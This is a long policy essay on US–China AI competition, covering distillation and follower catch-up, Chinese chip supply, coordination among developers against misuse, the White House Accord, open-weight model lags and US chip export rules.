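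If the US government nationalised American AI development, it could refuse foreign sales that competing companies would have wanted to make. That would remove one of the main reasons Davidson expects American technology to spread. But refusing those sales would leave the project with less revenue for buying chips, and foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

The leading company might even encourage a government takeover. Kokotajlo can imagine it persuading the government to pool American computing power to beat China, while the company's own executives or models stayed in charge. This would remove the company's domestic competitors without a conventional merger and give the government a larger project. The balance of power between them would depend on who controlled the chips and who could replace the people running the project.

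## Forces that let followers catch up

A developer that trails the leader can skip some of the leader's research by reading papers, hiring experienced staff, training on the answers of stronger models, stealing or downloading finished models, or waiting until the same capability costs less to build. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else.

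### How capability spreads

Published methods are free to read, but a follower needs good engineers to make them work and chips to train on. Leaders benefit from publication too, since American developers adopt Chinese techniques for saving computing power. Staff who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which expensive experiments failed. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China educated more than half of the world's leading AI researchers as undergraduates, and that a growing number stay there to work. Straight Arrow News' *The US is winning the AI race* cites Stanford data showing that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. These trends strengthen Chinese research, but they may also mean that fewer people learn an American laboratory's methods and later take them home.

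Companies can also leak secrets by accident. In 2026 a packaging error by Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code did not include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model, but they would have to break into a guarded network and find enough chips to run it, and they would still not know how to train its successor.

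An open-weight release gives everyone a finished model, so followers don't have to steal one. The American company Cursor built a coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Followers can also save money on training materials by waiting. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, and ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell these more widely and much more cheaply a few months later.

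To distil a model, a follower sends it many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model, often through large numbers of customer accounts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that the leaders have no better model to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. American companies spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower saves much of that computing by copying the solutions instead of searching for them. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

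Copying a model's answers is unlikely to put a follower ahead of that model. The follower could go further with its own reinforcement learning, especially in programming, where tests show whether the code works. But it would then have to pay for its own discoveries, as the leader does.

### What an old capability costs

Better methods and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, which helps a follower even if it doesn't copy a particular rival. Epoch AI finds that the computing power needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. Its rough central estimate is a factor of 6, but changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16 to 60. The table shows how each rate would reduce the cost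 of a training run that was originally $1 billion, if chip prices stayed the same.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million |
| 6-fold | $167 million | $28 million |
| 16-fold | $63 million | $3.9 million |
| 60-fold | $17 million | $0.3 million |

Cheaper hardware would reduce these costs further. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with the sixfold rate, this would lower the cost to about $16 million after two years. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

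The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The older figure of about 3 comes from models of 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists other estimates of about 3 or 4. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training, which have improved a great deal. It tracked the model that had so far used the least training compute to reach each level of capability.

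*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a less direct method. It estimates how much capability rises with computing power within families of similar models, then attributes the remaining improvement to better methods and data. Its main analysis excludes models known to be distilled. MIRI's approach counts every shortcut, including distillation, so it is more relevant in practice to a follower that is free to distil.

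MIRI's approach is very sensitive to errors. Underestimating the computing power behind one model can make it look like a breakthrough in efficiency. Newer models may also do well because their developers tuned them to the tests. The estimated yearly efficiency gains range from a factor of about 2 at one level of capability to about 30,000 at another. MIRI's central estimate is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200, which includes Epoch AI's estimate of 6.

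### Why a follower can stay behind

Better methods help the leader too, so a follower that matches last year's frontier may still be behind this year's. At the sixfold annual rate, a follower could spend $28 million to reproduce a capability that cost $1 billion two years earlier. A leader that again spent $1 billion could do the equivalent of 36 of the original training runs.

A simple formula gives the follower's lag. Suppose that the leader has R times as much computing power, that the power needed for a given capability falls by a factor a each year, and that the follower's own supply grows by a factor g. The lag in years is:

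lag = log R / log(a × g)

China's lag is about 12 months if we take the 16-fold American advantage in compute and assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year while the supply of compute grows 2.5-fold. With MIRI's rates of 16-fold and 60-fold for the yearly fall, the lag is nine months and just under seven months. The 12-month result is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress expects without distillation, and the shortest is close to the actual lag of six or seven months. The inputs are too uncertain for this to be strong evidence, but it makes sense that the rates that include distillation give shorter lags.

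Under the formula, falling costs alone do not close the gap. As long as R stays at 16 and the other rates do not change, the follower improves as fast as the leader and stays 12 months behind. If the follower obtained enough chips to reduce R to 4, the lag would fall to about six months, and it would disappear only if R fell to 1.

### China as the test

The case that China is catching up rests on a series of capable open-weight models. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which cost less than a tenth as much to use as Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. But part of the apparent catch-up may come from training for the tests. An analysis published before GLM 5.2 found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones.

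American companies and officials attribute much of China's progress to distillation. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to TechInformed. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. The rise could reflect better detection as well as more copying.

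The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) objects to calling this theft, because the companies used an interface open to any customer and took no weights or source code. The column also says that American companies routinely distil one another's models. Whether distillation is theft is a legal question that doesn't affect how much a follower learns from it.

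How much Chinese developers gain from the leaders' work is hard to establish. Anthropic argues that they have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, but it sells the models they copy and favours tighter controls. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, in agreement with the Institute for Progress. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain somewhat more than this, because distillation is only one way to benefit from leaders. It doubts that Chinese companies make up the difference by inventing better methods, since developers with more chips can run more experiments.

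### What Horinger shows about chips

Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, although China's own hardware is further behind. Epoch AI's November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre found that the site grew from about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. The world's largest AI data centre had reached that size in August 2024, two years earlier. Efficient methods, distillation and access to foreign chips presumably explain much of why the models lag less than the hardware. Developers can also use several sites, not just Horinger.

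Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in February 2028. It finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would fall from 7 percent of the record to about 3 percent. But Huawei is also building a campus at Wuhu that could reach 151,000 by the end of 2027. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI thinks the gap in data centres is narrowing but will not close this decade.

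Chips limit Chinese data centres more than electricity does. Xataka reports that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would have only about 40 percent of the computing power. Better memory production alone would not close this gap. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined advantage of roughly 100 times.

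China could become much less dependent on foreign suppliers. UBS estimates that domestic companies could make nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. That would make China harder to cut off, but if its total supply remained small, it would still have far fewer chips than the United States.

### Running costs, secrecy and unreleased models

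A follower also has to pay to run its models. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models was trained with about a tenth of the computation used for a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. But the newer model cost more to use because it wrote much more while working out its answers. Even if models and running costs were equal, a country with 16 times as many chips could run 16 times as many copies, which would matter greatly if AI agents did most research or cyber defence.

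Leaders can make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspected distillers. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 percent fall in the data distillers collect, although it expects them to find ways around the new measures. Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming skills, because customers can still see the code and many of the steps the model takes.

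Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer never releases. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the published American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. If American companies waited another six months before each release, Chinese models could look closer to the best public ones. But Chinese developers would also have older models to copy, so the true gap might not shrink, and it could grow if the American companies used their unreleased models to speed up their own research.

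### When catching up adds a pole

A follower joins the frontier when its lag shrinks to almost nothing. It then needs enough chips and original research to keep pace without relying on the leader's models. Followers would also catch up if the frontier stopped moving, either because research had become too hard or because the leaders had paused.

If the frontier keeps moving and the leader keeps its advantage in chips, the world divides into tiers, with followers behind the leader by a roughly constant lag. Open-weight releases may give dozens of countries the same older capability on the same day, but downloading a model does not by itself bring any of them closer to the frontier. Distillation can shorten the lag while making the follower more dependent on the leader, which can withdraw access.

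An actor can be a pole without reaching the frontier. If some level of AI were enough to protect a country's nuclear command and essential networks, reaching that level a year after the leader might be soon enough. But a smaller country with the same model as China, but without China's nuclear forces, might remain easy to coerce.

### Capability and deployment

A country whose models are less capable than a rival's can still get more work from AI by deploying them more widely. Suppose one country's AI can do half of all office tasks but only a fifth of its offices use it, so AI does 10 percent of the office work. Another country's AI can do 40 percent of the tasks and half of its offices use it, so AI does 20 percent.

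According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the US government seeks a lead mainly through the most capable models, while the Chinese government emphasises cheap, adequate ones, rapid adoption at home and exports. China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That could give it a large advantage if AI moves into factories.

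In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China and a group they call the G7+ as equal in AI models. They rate China as dominant in connected devices, but the G7+ as dominant in chips, cloud infrastructure and digital applications. It is therefore too simple to say that America leads in capability and China in deployment.

A lead in model quality and a lead in adoption matter for different purposes. Being first to find a flaw in a rival's software may depend on having the best model, even if only a few people use it. Economic growth depends more on how many businesses use AI well. Armed forces need both. *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) treats access to frontier models as necessary but not sufficient for a military advantage, because the forces must also integrate, test and deploy them.

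Deployment can lag for years even when everyone has the same model. Suppose the cost of an AI system that replaces a clerk halves every two years. If clerks earn $40,000 a year in one country and $5,000 in another, the system becomes worth buying six years later in the second country, because its cost has to halve three more times. Followers can download the model in an afternoon, but they need much longer to acquire reliable electricity, suitable machines and managers who know how to use them.

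## Controlling misuse when a few developers hold dangerous capability

A criminal group can benefit from a copied model without the factories and trained managers that a country would need, and it needs only one source for the capability it wants. If five developers each have a model that could help with a cyberattack and four refuse every dangerous request, the group can turn to the fifth. How well a few developers prevent misuse therefore depends on how their precautions combine.

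### Three ways precautions combine

A public good benefits people whether or not they help provide it. Economists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount anyone contributes, and under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city, and each rule has a counterpart in AI misuse.

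| Rule | Defence of a city | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | One wall, as strong as all the builders' work put together | Mass fraud, where each scam that any developer blocks reduces the harm |
| Weakest link | One wall, no better than its lowest point | Help with making a pathogen, where one careless source is enough |
| Best shot | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | A flaw in widely used software, where one developer's published fix can protect everyone |

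Cybercrime combines the last two. Attackers look for the most permissive model, while defenders need only one good team to find a flaw and publish the fix.

Hirshleifer expected people to shirk least under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can leave the work to others, and most under the best-shot rule, where each can wait for someone else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in experiments where participants moved in turn.

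However, members of a club may not care equally about preventing harm. In Varian's model, the participant with the least to gain from reliability, relative to the cost of effort, sets the level for all, and the others gain nothing by exceeding it. Suppose that each unit of precaution cuts the remaining risk of a leak by a factor of about 2.7. A developer that would lose 50 times the cost of a unit if its model leaked stops adding precautions when the risk falls to 2 percent. One that would lose only twice that cost stops at 50 percent. The second developer may accept this risk because it expects other people to bear most of the damage, even if it is well informed and not reckless.

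### One careless developer among four careful ones

Suppose that each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of a serious leak in a given year, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and that the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 4 percent with two developers, 10 percent with five and 33 percent with twenty. If one of the five instead has a 50 percent chance, the total for the group rises to 54 percent. It would take about 38 developers at 2 percent each to create as much risk, so the least careful developer matters more than the number of developers.

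The number of developers still matters indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of being careless, the yearly risk of a leak is 13 percent with two developers, 30 percent with five and 76 percent with twenty. This is the best argument for limiting misuse by keeping the group small, though twenty well-chosen developers would still be safer than two badly chosen ones.

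Leaks may not be independent. Developers use similar safeguards, so a trick that defeats one model may defeat several. If five developers each had a 2 percent chance of a leak and always failed together, the chance of any leak would be 2 percent, compared with about 10 percent if they failed independently, but a single failure would expose all five models.

The formula also assumes that every developer's precautions reduce the risk, as they do with theft. They reduce it less if misusers can choose among models. A group that can try five models will use the one that refuses least, and stricter filters on the other four won't stop it. In that case, Varian's strict rule is the better guide.

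### Why large groups settled on the lowest effort

In 1990 the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published experiments on a weakest-link game in which nobody gains by shirking unless somebody else shirks too. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which can stand for effort, without talking to one another. From the payoff table in Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, each person's earnings per round were:

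$0.60 + $0.20 × lowest choice in the group − $0.10 × own choice

If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. A person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10, whereas choosing 1 guaranteed $0.70. Every participant could see that 7 was best for all, but after the third round the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching the highest effort.

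In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber combined these results with those of later studies. The percentages describe the lowest choice in each group's fifth round.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Highest effort (7) | Lowest effort (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

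Group size matters partly because small doubts about each participant add up to a large doubt about the whole group. If the others choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays better on average only when there is at least a 50 percent chance that all of them choose 7. In a pair, a participant has to be only 50 percent sure that the other will choose 7. In a group of five, a participant has to be 84 percent sure of each of the others, and in a group of sixteen, about 95 percent sure.

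Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran a version in which choosing a high effort level cost nothing, and groups quickly moved to the highest level. When the researchers restored the cost, the groups fell back to the lowest level, even though they had just seen that they could all do better.

### What carries over to AI developers

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that such failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Later experimenters found many ways to prevent them, including letting participants talk, letting them see one another's choices and making effort cheaper. AI developers can do all of these to some extent by meeting, publishing their safeguards and sharing misuse-detection tools that lower the cost of caution for the least careful among them. Five developers are also far fewer than sixteen students, but cooperation was much lower in groups of six than in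 groups of two, so five may still be too many.

Moving in turn also helps, because nobody has to guess what the others will do. In Varian's model, if one participant visibly acts first, the only stable result is the highest level of effort that the least concerned participant would accept. A developer that announces strong safeguards before its rivals decide on theirs may therefore raise the whole club's level, but only as far as the least concerned member will accept.

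Weber showed that a group can grow without its effort falling to the minimum. He started with pairs and added people on a schedule everyone knew, until each group had twelve. When newcomers had seen the results of all earlier rounds, several groups kept their effort above the minimum, some at the highest level. When newcomers had not, every group ended at the lowest effort, as did all five groups that began with twelve people. For an AI club, this favours agreeing on standards among a few developers and admitting others once they have seen the standards work. Unlike Weber's newcomers, though, an AI developer can reach the frontier without anyone's permission.

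The experiments are too optimistic in two respects. A participant who chose 1 while everyone else chose 7 lost money by doing so, but a developer that skimps on safeguards may win customers or release its model sooner, as in the racing models. Agreement is then not enough, because each developer still gains by breaking it. The participants also saw the results of every choice within minutes, whereas weak safeguards can go unnoticed for years if nobody exploits them, and then fail badly.

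### Safeguards in the present club

The leading developers differ widely in how they guard against misuse. Some keep their most dangerous models behind an interface where they can screen requests, identify customers and close accounts. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these controls, even if it trained filters into the model.

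Comparisons of developers' wider safety practices show a similar spread. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades of around C. The other five developers it assessed, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got around D. These grades cover much more than misuse and are almost a year old, but a gap between the best and worst developers makes a weakest-link problem hard.

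Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, which may change this clause.

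The clause makes sense if misusers can switch between developers, since one developer's filter does little good when another offers the same help. It makes less sense for theft and other independent leaks. If four careful developers responded to a rival with a 50 percent risk of a leak by letting their own risks rise from 2 to 10 percent each, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 54 to 67 percent. All four would still be much safer than the rival, so they could meet the requirement to stay more protective, though probably not the one about overall risk. Much depends on who makes that judgement, which the framework leaves to OpenAI itself.

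### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers misuse as well as accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
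2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. In the coordination experiments, talking helped even when participants were not bound by what they said. The Accord likewise creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the Accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

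The Accord's main weakness as a common minimum standard is that signatories do not have to meet the same test. It names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six companies could hire six different auditors, and the least demanding would then set the level of protection. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's AI task force has met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor. The deadline makes the audits harder to postpone but does not make them equally strict.

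Federal testing of models before release is also voluntary, and the framework for it was still secret three months after Trump's June executive order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. While the framework is secret, a developer cannot easily tell whether its rivals face the same checks.

### Who could enforce a common floor

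The US government could impose one on American developers. It forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June, and Congress could turn the Accord's four layers into law. But Washington has so far preferred persuasion. In its order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the White House wrote of "working collaboratively with the private sector".

States have gone further on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments. It applies whether or not a company has signed a federal accord. But it does not require an audit, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company that earns billions.

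Courts might do more than either. Varian shows that making each party pay for any harm, whatever care it took, does not generally produce the best level of effort in a weakest-link system, but a negligence rule can. Under such a rule, the court sets a standard of due care, and after a failure anyone who fell short pays for the others' losses. The standard also lets each party know how much effort to expect from the rest, which participants in the 1990 experiments did not know.

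The Accord could help create such a standard even though nobody can enforce the Accord directly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, including for companies that did not sign. If five developers use outside auditors and a sixth does not, a victim's lawyer can ask why the sixth didn't. However, this works only after harm has occurred, and only if the victim can trace the harm to a model whose developer can afford the damages, which no company could after a pandemic.

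None of these authorities can set minimum standards for developers in China, and Beijing cannot set them for developers in California, so each government would have to police its own companies and trust the other to do the same. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states have reason to cooperate on preventing misuse because they all want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, as they did with uranium. They recommend tracking advanced chips, securing model weights against theft and encouraging companies to build in safeguards against malicious use.

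The two governments' shared interest in preventing misuse is strongest for weapons that would harm everyone, such as an engineered pathogen. It is weaker for cybercrime, since a government may tolerate a gang that attacks only its rival, and may want offensive cyber tools for itself. The governments would therefore find it easier to agree on minimum standards for biology than for hacking.

US and Chinese talks have only begun to deal with misuse. In VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), people briefed on preparations for the Shenzhen summit said that some of the planned talks would focus on managing it. The encouraging results for pairs in the 1990 experiments may not apply to the two governments, because each person in a pair controlled their own choices. Washington and Beijing would have to answer for every developer under them, so the smallest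 effort could come from any of a dozen companies.

### Open-weight models and the defenders' head start

However careful they were, a few leading developers could not control misuse for long if other developers released the weights of similar models a few months later. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The leading developers cannot solve this problem with their own rules, and can decide only how long the dangerous capability is available solely through an interface.

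In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is close to their general lag. If this gap holds, a frontier model that can find serious flaws in common software will have a freely available equivalent within about half a year.

That delay can still be useful, because defenders can use the frontier model first. They can search their own software for flaws, write fixes and distribute them before most criminals have a tool of the same quality. The June executive order would lengthen this head start by encouraging developers to give access to the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set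 the period at 90 days.

The benefit of a head start depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose that writing a fix takes one month and that the number of unprotected computers then halves every two months. The table shows how many computers would remain unprotected when an equivalent open-weight model appeared.

| Lag of open-weight models | Defenders start at release | Defenders start 30 days before |
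|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 25% |
| 7 months | 13% | 9% |

In this example, three extra months of lag help much more than 30 days of early access, but installing fixes faster could help as much as either. If the number of unprotected computers halved every month, a four-month lag with no early access would leave 13 percent of them exposed.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows the harm that slow patching can do. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but the attack still disrupted British hospitals and spread to computers around the world. Small organisations and owners of old equipment are usually the last to get a fix, and they are unlikely to be among a developer's trusted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to another 150 organisations by June. These are a tiny fraction of the organisations that criminals might attack.

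Defenders also need a new head start with each generation of models, since a stronger model will find flaws that the last one missed. In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower cost of effort relative to what is at stake. A large bank with its own security team can probably keep that advantage, but a small clinic may not, unless its software supplier does the security work for it.

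### Why the head start helps less in biology

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first widely tested vaccine that December, about eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast. Suppose open-weight models trailed frontier models by four to seven months in biology too. If defenders began work on a vaccine the day a frontier model came out and matched that eleven-month pace, they would finish four to seven months after an equivalent open-weight model appeared. The institute's figure is for cyber tasks, however, and the lag in biology may be different.

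Defenders also would not know which vaccine to make. A bank can use an AI model to examine the software it runs, but a health agency would have to guess which pathogen an attacker might choose. Publishing the most dangerous possibilities so that others could prepare would give attackers a list of ideas. Measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and early detection, do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, but they usually take years to put in place.

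Unlike hacking, a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill even when the attacker has a capable model, so a leaked model does not amount to a weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens and refuse suspicious requests, a precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite for safeguards in AI. But a buyer needs only one supplier to miss a dangerous order. If twenty suppliers each miss such an order 2 percent of the time, a buyer who tries all of them has a 33 percent chance of getting it, unless the suppliers warn one another about the orders they refuse.

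## Tiered access and rival technology blocs

Governments and AI developers decide which countries may have dangerous capabilities. A DNA supplier makes a similar decision when it turns away a suspicious buyer. Governments and developers can ration five things, which differ in who controls them and whether the supplier can take them back.

| What is rationed | Who can withhold it | Whether the supplier can withdraw it later |
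|---|---|---|
| Chips | The government that licenses their export | Hardly, once they have arrived |
| Cloud capacity | The data centre's operator, or the government that licenses its chips | Yes, at once |
| Access to a model | The developer or its government | Yes, at once |
| Model weights | The developer or its government | No, once others have copies |
| Features, such as finding software flaws | The developer | Yes, if the model runs on the developer's computers |

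A country that owns its chips and has downloaded model weights is safer than one that rents access, because it can keep using both after a dispute with the supplier, although it may not get newer ones. Governments usually ration access by nationality or location, while companies can also consider who a customer is and how the customer uses a model.

### The Diffusion Rule and the export programme

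The most systematic attempt to ration advanced chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025 and which sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import the chips without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes would get none. Dozens of others fell into a middle tier, which capped each country's imports. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates in this tier.

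The rule counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a US government measure of computing power. A buyer in the middle tier could import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A company there that met American security standards could get more than six times the rule's ordinary limit for its entire country. Large cloud companies with a general authorisation had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

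Its drafters were worried partly about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of Malaysia's new capacity served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

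In the meantime Washington tried to win countries over by selling to them. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign markets, and the government helps finance and promote the ones it selects. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* calls this kind of strategy mercantilist, because a country that wants market share has little reason to withhold its products. The paper contrasts it with guarding AI as a military resource and with the Diffusion Rule's use of access to build alliances.

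The Trump administration has increasingly tied access to American AI to negotiations over trade, security and diplomacy, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates made American chips a central subject of their talks with Trump.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department returned to licensing with a rule that focuses on who uses the computing power. It took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, as cited in The Vanguard USA's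 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Splitting the work among several buildings does not avoid the rule if the operator links them to share it. An operator that takes on Chinese customers years after buying its chips also needs a licence, and if it refuses to tell its supplier who its customers are, the supplier has to assume that the rule applies. The rule also covers a customer who trains models on behalf of a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content.

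The rule separately requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only approved entities.

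The rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's tiers but created another ranking. Poland and Singapore were both in the middle tier in 2025. Singaporean buyers now need a licence, while Polish buyers generally don't unless they serve many Chinese customers. A country's rank can thus change within two years of its investment in a data centre, which will operate for much longer.

The threshold is low enough to constrain Chinese companies, which use roughly 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign clouds. To keep using them all without licences, the companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres. A site just below the threshold could still run models for customers or train small ones. At the efficiency assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 750 H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, but a run a thousand times larger would take 41 years.

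The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes this and describes signs of a split within the government, since the department's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The department also maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, even though some companies thought they were obeying the law.

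### Rationing models

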